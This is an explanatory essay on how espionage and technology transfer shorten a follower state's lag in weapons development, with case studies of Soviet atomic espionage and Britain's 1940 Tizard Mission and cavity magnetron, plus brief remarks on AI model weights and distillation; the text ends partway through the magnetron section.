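# How far espionage and technology transfer shorten a military follower's lag, from the atomic bomb to AI

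## What is a follower's lag, and what can shorten it?

Technology transfer is the movement of knowledge, equipment or skill from people who have mastered a technology to people who have not. Between states it may happen openly, as when an ally hands over a design or a firm sells a licence, or through espionage, without the owner's consent. Many of the major weapons of the last century spread partly through such transfers. During the Second World War, Soviet agents worked inside the project that built the first atomic bombs, and Britain shared much of its military research with the United States. Jet engines and missiles later passed between states through sales, aid and copying. Governments now worry that a competitor might imitate or steal an artificial intelligence (AI) system that took a company years to develop.

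Scholars disagree about how much a state gains by copying others' technology. Many international relations scholars have assumed an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that a state that starts late can use research others paid for and so close the gap fairly quickly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) rejects this for modern weapons. It argues that military technology has grown so complex since the second industrial revolution that copying the best weapons has become harder, despite globalisation and better communications. Its evidence comes from two cases, the British-German naval rivalry before the First World War and China's attempts to match American stealth fighters, which is a narrow base for so general a claim. Because the claim is partly about time, one can test it only after deciding how to measure the time a follower takes to catch up.

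### Counting the years

The follower's lag is the time from the date the leader first has a capability (L) to the date the follower has its equal (F), or F − L. The time a transfer saves is A − F, where A is the date the follower would have succeeded without it. If a leader has a new missile in year 0 and a follower with stolen drawings has an equal one in year 6, the lag is six years. If the follower would have needed until year 9 without the drawings, the drawings saved three years.

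A historian can look up L and F, but A is the date of something that never happened, so every figure for time saved rests on an estimate. One way to estimate A is to compare the follower with another state that had no help, though no two states have the same industry or sense of urgency. Another is to use forecasts from the period, but these may be very imprecise. The historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb that ranged from two years to twenty to never, none of which explicitly allowed for espionage.

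Some estimates of the time saved come from the follower itself. The Los Angeles Times (1985), citing a Pentagon study, reported a Soviet estimate that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved the Soviet aviation and radar industries about five years of development. Pentagon officials would not say how they had obtained the estimate. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (US Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) describes how the Soviets produced such figures. Ministries evaluated the material they had received, and the Central Committee of the Communist Party received a yearly report of the savings. Ministries that had requested foreign material had a motive to show that it was useful. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls, so it had no reason to lower the figure.

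It also matters whether a saving is measured in labor or in calendar time. According to the same Pentagon paper, copying one American machine, a tester for memory chips, saved the Soviets several hundred man-years of effort. Four hundred man-years is two years' work for two hundred engineers, but saving that much labor may bring a project's completion date forward by a good deal or hardly at all, depending on what else was holding the project up.

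A follower's lag also depends on what counts as having a weapon. Gordin points out that forecasters in the 1940s seldom said whether they meant basic know-how, a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile or the means to deliver a bomb, so two people who both said "five years" could be predicting different events. For a follower, the most useful distinction is between first possession, when one example works, and fielding in numbers, when the armed forces have enough to matter.

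A transfer can shorten a follower's lag to first possession without shortening its lag to fielding, and may even lengthen the latter. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a study of how Soviet industry used Western technology, judged that an individual Soviet user could probably save time by importing a product instead of waiting for a domestic one, but that widespread use might have come sooner with home development. The Soviets seldom began the research needed to build the new technology into their own equipment until the import had run in a trial factory, and getting from first interest to factory operation generally took two to seven years.

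### What passes over by each route

Spies mostly steal documents and occasionally objects. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviet Union acquired about 100,000 Western documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year for military research, through spying, open collection, scientific exchanges and illegal trade combined. It estimated that Soviet projects used about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware. Spies can rarely bring back the engineer who drew the plans, so there is nobody to ask when a drawing is ambiguous.

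A willing donor can send that engineer. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a task force of industrialists and officials for the US Department of Defense, ranked the ways American firms passed technology abroad and put design and manufacturing information combined with substantial teaching at the top. It said this combination hands over nearly all of current practice in a relatively short time, gives the receiver a base for further advances, and cannot be undone. The board was considering commercial deals, such as building a complete factory for a foreign customer, so a sale that includes enough information and teaching can transfer as much as a gift.

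Most sales transfer much less. The buyer gets a finished product and instructions for running it. To make more, the buyer's engineers must reverse engineer it, taking an example apart and working out how to produce it. They can measure every part, but they won't find the maker's reasons for choosing that shape or the processes that failed along the way. The Defense Science Board concluded that selling products does not usually transfer current design and manufacturing technology, and that the know-how in operating and maintenance manuals is usually dated because it goes back to when the product was designed. The chairman came from Texas Instruments and the subcommittee heads from General Electric and similar companies, all of which stood to gain from freer exports of products. That may have biased the finding, but they also asked for strict control of some things their industries sold, including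 "keystone" equipment, the single specialised machine that completes a production line. A country that already has the rest of the line may need only that machine to multiply its output.

Publication requires the least effort from a follower, and it reaches every follower at once. It transfers documents and the knowledge that the technology is possible. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, notes that anyone building an atomic bomb after 1945 knew it could be done, which the first builders did not.

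Finally, a follower can learn from what a product does without having a copy of it. Someone who pays to use an AI system over the internet receives only its answers, but can collect them and train another system on them, a practice called distillation.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

Drawings, formulas and computer code are codified knowledge, which people can write down, copy and carry off. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or by working beside someone who already has it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, adopts the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "cannot effectively be stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers retired without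 passing on their skill, their successors would in part have to reinvent the weapon, even with the paperwork intact.

The standard demonstration that written sources may not be enough to copy a technology is a study of the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It cost at most a couple of thousand pounds, and an experienced builder could put one together in days or weeks. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) interviewed seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone from it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one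 detail the papers left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the upper electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Visits often failed as well, because the builders did not know which details mattered. Documents could even make the job harder. One laboratory gave out the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group got good results by filing the metal roughly to a template, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

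This was one cheap device in a field with little formal secrecy, and Collins allowed that somebody might build it from the literature, or reinvent it without reading anything. He also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, so the written record was improving. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked in a laboratory only if a technician there had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. A late follower may thus need less tacit knowledge than an early one, since toolmakers have built much of the skill into equipment. Where a weapons programme still lacks the skill, Dennis expects it to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but not to stop.

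A follower must also be able to use the knowledge it obtains. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, and argues that this ability comes largely from what the firm already knows. Its evidence includes an experiment in which students who had already learned Pascal learned a second programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, and studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of other people's. For a state that wants a weapon, absorptive capacity must also include industry and organisation, because a metallurgist who fully understands a stolen recipe still needs a furnace that reaches the right temperature.

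Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may shut itself out of it later. A follower's own research complicates any estimate of the time a transfer saves, because it speeds up the follower's independent work and also helps it use whatever it steals or buys. A follower that has done a lot of research can use a transfer well but has less time to save.

### The slowest part sets the date

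Even a perfect transfer that the follower fully understands may save little time, because the slowest part of a programme, the bottleneck, sets the finishing date however much time the follower saves on other parts.

Suppose a weapon needs a special material and a design, and the follower starts on both the same day. The material takes 4 years, and nobody can speed that up. The design takes 6 years without help, or 2 with stolen papers. The weapon is therefore ready in year 6 without the papers and in year 4 with them, because the material isn't ready until then. The papers save 4 years of design work but bring the weapon only 2 years nearer. If the design had taken 4 years without help, the papers would not have made the weapon ready any sooner, because the material would still have taken 4 years.

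In general, if the material takes M years, the design D years alone and D′ years with the papers, then

time saved = max(M, D) − max(M, D′).

With the first set of numbers this is 6 − 4 = 2 years. Even a complete design delivered on the first day would have saved no more than that, because the weapon would still have had to wait for the material. If the papers had arrived at the end of year 3 and the designers had still needed 2 years, the weapon would have been ready at the end of year 5, only one year sooner than without them.

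The example assumes that the follower knows in advance how long everything takes, which no real programme does. Suppose the design alone would take 4 years if all went well and 8 if a first test failed, with even odds of each. The papers then save nothing in the lucky case and 4 years in the unlucky one, or 2 on average. Anyone who saw only the lucky case would call them useless, although they had been good insurance. The streams of a real programme also depend on each other. Designers may need some of the material for experiments before they can finish, and a government can sometimes move engineers freed by the papers to production, so that a theft on one side of the programme speeds up the other.

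### Models, weights and computing

The AI systems that concern governments here are mostly large models that produce text, computer code or images. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure, which repeatedly has the model predict pieces of a huge body of data and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The computing this uses is called training compute. For a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, training takes great numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Anyone who has the resulting files and enough suitable computers can run the model without having trained it. Some developers let the public download these files, and their models are called open-weight models. Running a model also takes computing, called inference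 compute. The amount needed grows with the number of users and the length of the work they ask for, so a state might have enough chips to try out a model but far too few to give it to a whole army. The files don't contain the training data or methods, so having them is not enough to learn how to train a better model.

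## How much time did espionage save the Soviet atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Soviet agents had been sending Moscow material on the British and American work since 1941, and the bomb was largely a copy of an American one. Most historians who have guessed how much time the espionage saved put it at one to three years.

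### The programme by date

Soviet physicists had begun theoretical work on a bomb before Germany invaded in June 1941. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), described this work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. In a paper still unpublished at the time of the invasion, they calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of material. Most of the physicists then moved to war work, and the research stopped.

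In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a panel of physicists advising the British government, reported that Britain could build a bomb in two or three years. Moscow had the report by October. Holloway names John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" spy ring of British officials, as the spy who passed it on. The Soviet government did nothing with it for months. The German army was closing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. A journal review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, is more favorable to Beria, crediting him with starting and directing the atomic espionage and with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. In both accounts, the project began only on 28 September 1942, when Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. By then he had also received reports of German work and an appeal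 from the physicist Georgii Flerov. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist from Leningrad, was in charge by early 1943.

The project stayed small for the rest of the war. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for the laboratory, including support staff. The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to create a special committee two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, to run a crash programme. The following January he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

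A bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Enriching uranium in its rare isotope takes enormous separation plants. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists must then extract it from the fuel. The Soviet programme pursued both. Kurchatov started an experimental reactor in December 1946, four years after the first American one. A much larger reactor for making plutonium, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, started in June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet bomb test.

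In a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations with Otto Frisch had launched the British project, noted that the Soviet crash programme took about as long as the American one, even though the war had devastated the Soviet Union and its industrial base was much smaller. Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb in 1947, so the programme finished behind its own schedule.

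### What the agents passed

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, is the best documented of the atomic spies and was almost certainly the most important. He worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs, and in June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also knew about uranium enrichment because he had helped design the control system of an American enrichment plant. He confessed in 1950, and Russian archives have since confirmed much of what he passed. This included the fact that plutonium made in a reactor has a property that ruled out the Americans' first plan for using it, which Soviet laboratories could not have discovered at the time because they had no plutonium to measure.

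Theodore Hall was a nineteen-year-old physicist working on the plutonium bomb when he began to spy. The evidence against him comes mainly from wartime Soviet cables that American codebreakers deciphered and the U.S. government released in 1995. Hall came close to admitting it near the end of his life, but nobody ever charged him. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, confessed and testified. He saw only the workshop's side of the project and handed over a sample of one component. In Canada, the British physicist Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets a small amount of enriched uranium.

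George Koval was a professional intelligence officer, born in Iowa and trained in Moscow. His job as a radiation safety officer for the US Army let him move freely around plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio, that made materials for the bomb. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* traces his fame to Russian sources. In 2007 Vladimir Putin made him a Hero of the Russian Federation, and the Defence Ministry's newspaper reported that the makers of the first Soviet bomb had followed his recipe for one part of it. Holloway made a more modest claim to the magazine, that Koval's reports helped the Soviets connect the work at Oak Ridge with the work at Los Alamos. The newspaper's claim may be inflated, since it accompanied the award and military intelligence had its own reputation to protect. The Red Army had discharged Koval in 1949 as a private with no high award, though he blamed that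 on his foreign background and on official anti-Semitism.

The most recently identified Los Alamos spy is Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whom Klehr and Haynes (2019) named as the fourth in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. They are sure that he spied, since an FBI informant's reports match a 1947 KGB message. It is less clear what he passed. A lawyer who had been his go-between boasted that Seborer had handed over the "formula" for the bomb, but the KGB message describes his group as hardly used. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, which draws on the laboratory's classified library, rejects a newspaper's claim that he probably knew more than the other spies, on the grounds that his work showed him only part of the project. It still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging.

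For some years people also believed that a physicist code-named "Perseus" had spied for the Soviets. The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by atomic scientists, treated him as real in a 1994 newsletter and repeated a KGB claim that there had been about ten agents of Fuchs's calibre in the West. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was then still alive and unexposed. Estimates from those years of the time espionage saved were therefore probably too high if they relied on many unnamed physicists.

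### How Soviet scientists used the material

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where the information came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, he would propose a promising line of research or raise an idea in a seminar, then leave the physicists to pursue it on their own. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Khariton, who directed the weapons laboratory, saw some of the papers. Many others supposed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems elsewhere.

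Because of the secrecy, most of the people who could have judged a stolen document never saw it. The secrecy also limits the historical evidence. Soviet physicists who later said that they had done the work themselves were often sincere, because they could not have known what Kurchatov had read. Intelligence officers knew what they had delivered but not how much of it the laboratories would soon have found anyway. Only a few people knew both the intelligence and the laboratory work, and one of them, Kurchatov, died in 1960.

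At the time, Igor Kurchatov wrote enthusiastically about the intelligence material, telling the official Mikhail Pervukhin that it allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But he wanted the work to continue and had good reason to show his superiors that their spies were useful.

Beria remained suspicious of both the intelligence reports and his own scientists. A KGB officer recalled that Beria had feared from the beginning that the reports were a trick to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. When Kurchatov started up the first reactor, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. After the bomb test, he drove over to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

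Khariton's team independently checked everything in Fuchs's description because it could not be sure the description was reliable. Repeating the work took much of the labor that the stolen papers might have saved, but the papers may still have saved time, because it is quicker to confirm a result than to find it among a dozen possibilities.

The Soviets copied the American bomb for similar reasons. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and chose the design on which they had information. The Americans had already exploded two of these bombs, so the Soviets knew that a faithful copy would work. A failure would have used up plutonium that had taken more than a year to make, and the scientists believed they might be imprisoned or killed for it. The stolen design therefore reduced the risk of failure, even if Soviet physicists could have produced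 their own design by the same date.

### Estimates of the time saved

Holloway's book estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The actual test was in August 1949, so by his estimate espionage saved between sixteen and forty months, though people usually quote the saving as one to two years. He bases the estimate mainly on the strength of Soviet physics before the war. The scientists understood the problem well enough to use what the spies sent, and for the same reason they could have solved it alone, more slowly.

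Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates that Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviets "probably a year to two years", on much the same reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists put the saving at about two years "according to some estimates", without saying who made them or how.

Mark Kramer, the director of Cold War studies at Harvard, leans toward a higher estimate, though he gave no number of years. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* quotes him as saying that espionage helped Soviet weapon scientists much more than they would admit, by pointing them in the right direction and sparing them false leads.

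In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can put a good number on the time espionage saved, because the Soviets redid all the work independently. Most of the work in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. The Soviets had some stolen information on how to do this, he says, but had to work out most of it themselves. If he is right, the time saved must come mostly from the rest of the programme, which took less work.

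### The uranium and plutonium bottleneck

In August 1945 the Soviet government had barely prospected for uranium and did not know where it would get any. According to Gordin, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had helped the Western allies corner 97 per cent of the known world supply. The Soviets did not find out until 1946 that their occupation zone in Germany held very large deposits.

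According to official figures for 1951, about half of the more than 600,000 people in the Soviet atomic programme were mining uranium or looking for it. Some 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the bomb materials.

In 1945, Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. This captured material, far more than spies could have smuggled out, sped up the first Soviet reactor. According to Khariton, Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Some estimates put the time saved by all the espionage at a year too, but a year saved on the reactor did not necessarily bring the first bomb test a year closer.

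Uranium enrichment is the best test of how much information helped without the industry to use it. Fuchs knew enrichment well, and the Soviets pursued it from the start of the crash programme. Yet they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after they exploded a plutonium bomb. Holloway thinks they would have tested a uranium bomb first if they had produced the material sooner.

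Holloway recalled that the engineers also had to close the plutonium production reactor for a year, but the reactor started in June 1948 and the bomb was tested in August 1949, which leaves hardly any time for so long a stoppage. However long the reactor was closed, the bomb came soon after the plutonium, so plutonium seems to have set the date. The stolen design can have saved time only if a Soviet design would have been ready later than the plutonium.

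Without espionage, the Soviet bomb might not have come much later. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and had a bomb to test about 28 months later, in July 1945. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946. At the same speed, it would have finished in the late summer of 1948, a year before there was enough plutonium for a bomb, so on that reckoning the stolen papers saved no time.

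The property of plutonium that Fuchs reported makes this too optimistic. Los Alamos discovered it in 1944 and needed about a year to work out another way of using the material. Without spies, a Soviet laboratory would have discovered it when it first had plutonium to study. If that was only after the production reactor started, in late 1948, and the Soviets recovered as quickly as the Americans, they would have had a bomb in late 1949, a few months after the real date. A two-year recovery would have meant late 1950, and a three-year recovery late 1951. The experimental reactor might have given them small samples and an earlier warning, which would reduce the time espionage saved. But Los Alamos had more equipment and probably a greater concentration of talent than any Soviet laboratory, so the Soviets would probably not have recovered as quickly.

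This arithmetic makes it plausible that espionage saved one to two years, and conceivable that it saved only a few months. An estimate of three years assumes that the Soviets would also have been slower to make plutonium without espionage, and there is a fair argument that they would have been. Reports from Britain helped persuade Stalin to start a project in 1942, and Kurchatov was working on his reactor design from 1943. Without espionage, he might not have begun that work until after Hiroshima.

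The value of the head start again depends on uranium. In 1943 Kurchatov had far too little for the type of reactor he eventually built, and he could not have finished one before the German uranium arrived, no matter how good his drawings were. Some of what the spies reported about production also became public in August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth Report, its official history of the project. And the Soviets, like the Americans, pursued every route at once, so knowing which routes had worked did not save them from having to try the others. They probably did learn from it where to send their best people.

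The agents might have saved more time if Moscow had acted on their reports sooner. It had good evidence from late 1941 that a bomb was possible, and a description of one from 1945, but it began the crash programme only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An earlier start on prospecting for uranium, the slowest part of the project, might have brought the test forward by more than any stolen design did. But it is doubtful that the country could have spared the people during the war, at least before 1944.

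### American forecasts as a baseline

American forecasts from the time did not account for espionage, so they look like estimates of what the Soviets could do alone. For some of these forecasts, the table shows the time saved, counted from the first Soviet test in August 1949 to the forecast date. The October 1946 forecast comes from Smithsonian Magazine, and Gordin collected the others.

| Forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Time saved, if the forecast was right |
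|---|---|---|
| Groves, November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years |
| US intelligence, October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 | a few months to 4 years |
| The physicist Arthur Compton, 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not by 1970 | 3 to 20 years or more |
| CIA, September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 10 months to nearly 4 years |

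The individual forecasts were as uncertain as the spread between them suggests. Groves gave three different ranges in three months. Five years was a popular forecast, and people who said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away were still saying it was five years away in 1948. Gordin also notes that the armed services' forecasts suited their interests. The Air Force, which would deliver America's bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared losing its relevance, expected a long wait.

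The greater difficulty is that the forecasters were wrong about several things. The United States had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union. Groves believed that uranium was rare and that he controlled nearly all of it, but it turned out to be reasonably plentiful once people looked. He judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, and did not expect Stalin to put the bomb ahead of everything else, including the needs of an impoverished population, or to send prisoners to mine the ore. The gap between Groves's forecast and the actual date therefore reflects uranium from German mines and prison labor as well as espionage.

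Bethe and Seitz came closest, and their estimate of 1951 matches the early end of Holloway's range. They asked sensible questions about scientific talent, industry, incentives and access to uranium. But Gordin argues that the shortage of uranium and ruined heavy industry did slow the Soviets most, as Groves had expected, and that the physicists came closer than he did because Stalin forced the pace on everything except the physics. If so, the two estimates agree on 1951 for partly different reasons, and the agreement adds only a little to the case for Holloway's date.

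In September 1948 the CIA named mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet plutonium reactor had already been running for three months. By then the Soviets could not have been five years from a bomb, even without Fuchs's papers, unless their designers had failed repeatedly. The forecast was wrong mostly because the agency underestimated how far the programme had already come.

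Another possible baseline is Britain, which did not test a bomb until October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This suggests that even first-hand knowledge saves little time when a government puts fewer people and less money into the industrial work.

### The 1951 bomb and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviets tested their second bomb on 24 September 1951, with a yield of 38 kilotons of TNT, compared with about 20 for the first. Weapons and Warfare describes it as an improved version with half the weight and twice the force of the bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet designers could evidently improve greatly on the American design within about two years of copying it.

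The 1951 test supports the lower estimates of time saved, since people who could improve the design so quickly might have produced a workable one without Fuchs. But by then they had learned from building the first bomb, they had a steady supply of plutonium, and a failure would have mattered less after one success. The test is therefore good evidence of Soviet skill but weak evidence of what the same people would have managed in 1949 without a model to work from.

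The hydrogen bomb, which draws most of its energy from the fusion of light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb, gives a cleaner comparison because the stolen material was wrong. The Soviets learned early that the physicist Edward Teller was working on such a weapon at Los Alamos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an agent's questions about it in 1947 made Fuchs think Moscow had other sources. In 1948 he passed on the American position as of 1946, after a conference that Teller had organised. The Americans later found that the leading idea at that conference did not work.

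Two Soviet groups worked on the hydrogen bomb, one under Zeldovich and the other under the physicist Igor Tamm. Only Zeldovich's group had Fuchs's material. Tamm's group checked the Zeldovich group's calculations and concluded that the design would fail. Andrei Sakharov, a young member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different design, and Holloway has found no sign that intelligence played any part in it. Both groups began working on Sakharov's design, and the Soviets tested it in August 1953 with a yield of 400 kilotons.

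The false lead may not have delayed the Soviets much. It gave Zeldovich's group an idea that failed, but it also prompted the leadership to set up both groups, and Sakharov found his alternative while that idea was still being examined. Without Fuchs's 1948 report, the Soviets might have wasted less effort but started later.

A public American announcement moved the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme forward. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop one. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

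Sakharov's first design could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Americans had already tested one that could in November 1952, with a yield of ten megatons, or ten million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested their equivalent in November 1955, at 1.6 megatons. Shortly before that test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, though they thought it probable from the size of the American explosions. Holloway takes this to mean that the Soviets had worked it out themselves. They did, however, know from observing the American tests that very large yields were possible.

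The lag from the American hydrogen bomb test to the Soviet one was three years, about a year shorter than for the atomic bomb, even though the Soviets had no useful stolen design. By then they had reactors, mines and trained designers, which they had almost entirely lacked in 1945.

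## What did British sharing give the United States in the Second World War?

In 1940 and 1941 Britain sent the still-neutral United States both documents and experts, whereas Soviet agents could bring Moscow a description of a bomb but not the engineers who had built it. The three most important British gifts were a radio tube that made short-wave radar practical, a jet engine, and a report arguing that an atomic bomb was feasible. Each probably saved the Americans between a few months and two years. By 1945 the United States had overtaken Britain in radar production and atomic bomb development, and in 1946 Congress ended the nuclear exchange.

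### The Tizard Mission

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had chaired the committee behind Britain's first radar network, suggested early in 1940 that Britain share its military secrets with the United States and Canada in return for help with production. Winston Churchill, who became prime minister that May, was sceptical at first. He gave final approval on 9 August, according to Redhead's *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (2001). Tizard flew ahead, and most of his small team followed by sea with a black metal box of manuals, blueprints and circuit diagrams. Imperial War Museums lists the subjects as radar, rockets, jet engines, the uranium bomb and proximity fuses, which explode a shell when it passes close to its target.

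France had just fallen, and Britain expected an invasion. *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016), a history of early codebreaking cooperation published by the US National Security Agency, quotes the letter in which the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, made the offer to share secrets to President Roosevelt. Lothian said that Britain was not proposing a bargain, but he hoped it could use "the full resources of the radio industry" in the United States. Earlier attempts to trade secrets had failed, and the heads of the US Army and Navy had repeatedly refused to share an American bombsight that Britain wanted.

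Britain also had more to gain from sharing its secrets than from keeping them. It did not have the factories to mass-produce its best radar tube, according to the American Physical Society's page *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

### The cavity magnetron

Radar finds an aircraft or ship by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. In 1939 British coastal stations worked at wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres, and experimental airborne sets at 1.5 metres. Beam width depends on the ratio of wavelength to antenna size, so at those wavelengths an antenna small enough for an aircraft sends out a very wide beam, and echoes from the ground hide the target. ibiblio's *Tizard Mission introduces Airborne Radar to the U.S* describes an American night-fighter radar that worked at 10 centimetres and got a ten-degree beam from a dish 76 centimetres across. At 1.5 metres the same beam would need a dish more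 than eleven metres across.

The hard part was producing enough power at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. In a cavity magnetron, a hot rod at the centre of a copper block gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the rod. As they pass the mouths of cavities drilled in the copper, they set up electrical oscillations inside, much as blowing across a bottle makes a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength.

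John Randall and Henry Boot of Birmingham University settled the basic design of their magnetron in one afternoon in November 1939. Their first tube, its joints closed with sealing wax, ran in February 1940 and gave 400 watts continuously at 9.8 centimetres. Engineers at the General Electric Company in Wembley, a British firm unconnected with the American General Electric, made it compact and ran it in short pulses at high voltage. A French engineer helped them by bringing a magnetron on 8 May 1940, six weeks before France surrendered. Its larger, coated cathode (the part that gives off electrons) could supply much bigger currents. By August the British tube produced pulses of about 10 kilowatts, and a British team took one to America.

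American microwave sources were far weaker than the British magnetron. Brittain (1985), in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, describes a 1934 experiment in which Army and industry engineers detected a ship half a mile away using a magnetron that gave about 2.5 watts at 9 centimetres. Two years later the Army group decided that the available magnetrons were too weak to detect aircraft and moved to longer wavelengths. In 1940 the US government asked a committee under Alfred Loomis, a financier with his own laboratory, to reconsider microwaves, but according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory the committee found no source powerful enough. Peak power in a pulse isn't directly comparable with continuous power, but Brittain also compares the British tube with the conventional ones planned for an American radar of the time. The British tube had about five times their power at four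 times the frequency.

### From the demonstration to sets in service

The British showed Loomis and his colleagues the magnetron on 19 September 1940 and the drawings at the end of the month. Bell Telephone Laboratories switched the tube on in New Jersey on 6 October. Bell's engineers then X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the drawings had six, and suspected a trick. When they telephoned E. C. S. Megaw, who led the Wembley work, he was puzzled too, but then remembered that he had changed the number of cavities for the twelfth tube and forgotten to revise the drawings.

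Bell had several copies by mid-November, and by 2 December it had delivered five to the Radiation Laboratory, a new centre for microwave radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The laboratory was testing a primitive radar on a roof that month. According to Google Arts & Culture, the laboratory held its first airborne tests in March 1941, in a B-18 bomber. The US Navy flew one of the laboratory's sets from August to October, according to Patriots Point, a naval museum.

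Copying the tube had taken about two months, but getting from there to squadrons with factory-made radar took more than a year and a half. In June 1942 the Army Air Forces formed a group to develop submarine hunting. According to the group's history, reproduced on the website U-boat Archive, its first microwave sets, built by MIT, performed well but needed experienced mechanics because nothing in them was standard. The group also received eight aircraft with the first commercially built microwave sets that the Air Forces used. These were less reliable than expected and failed most often in their first fifty hours. Most of the group's operators and mechanics knew only an older radar and had to be retrained.

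The older British radar is a useful comparison because it did not depend on the new tube. In November 1940 the Army Air Corps saw a British 1.5-metre set working in an American aircraft and immediately arranged to make its own version. According to ibiblio, Western Electric delivered the sets in 1942, and the first confirmed kill came in April 1943. American industry needed more than a year to deliver the sets even with a complete working model. Most of the delay after the transfer came from production and training.

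### How many months the magnetron saved

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, wrote in his diary that Loomis had told him the Americans could now start "two years ahead of where we were". Loomis made this guess in the first excitement. Abraham Sinkov, who led the first visit by American codebreakers to their British counterparts in early 1941, also thought his trip would save two years, on German and Italian codes. Sherman reports, however, that some American intelligence officers doubted whether the visit had been a success.

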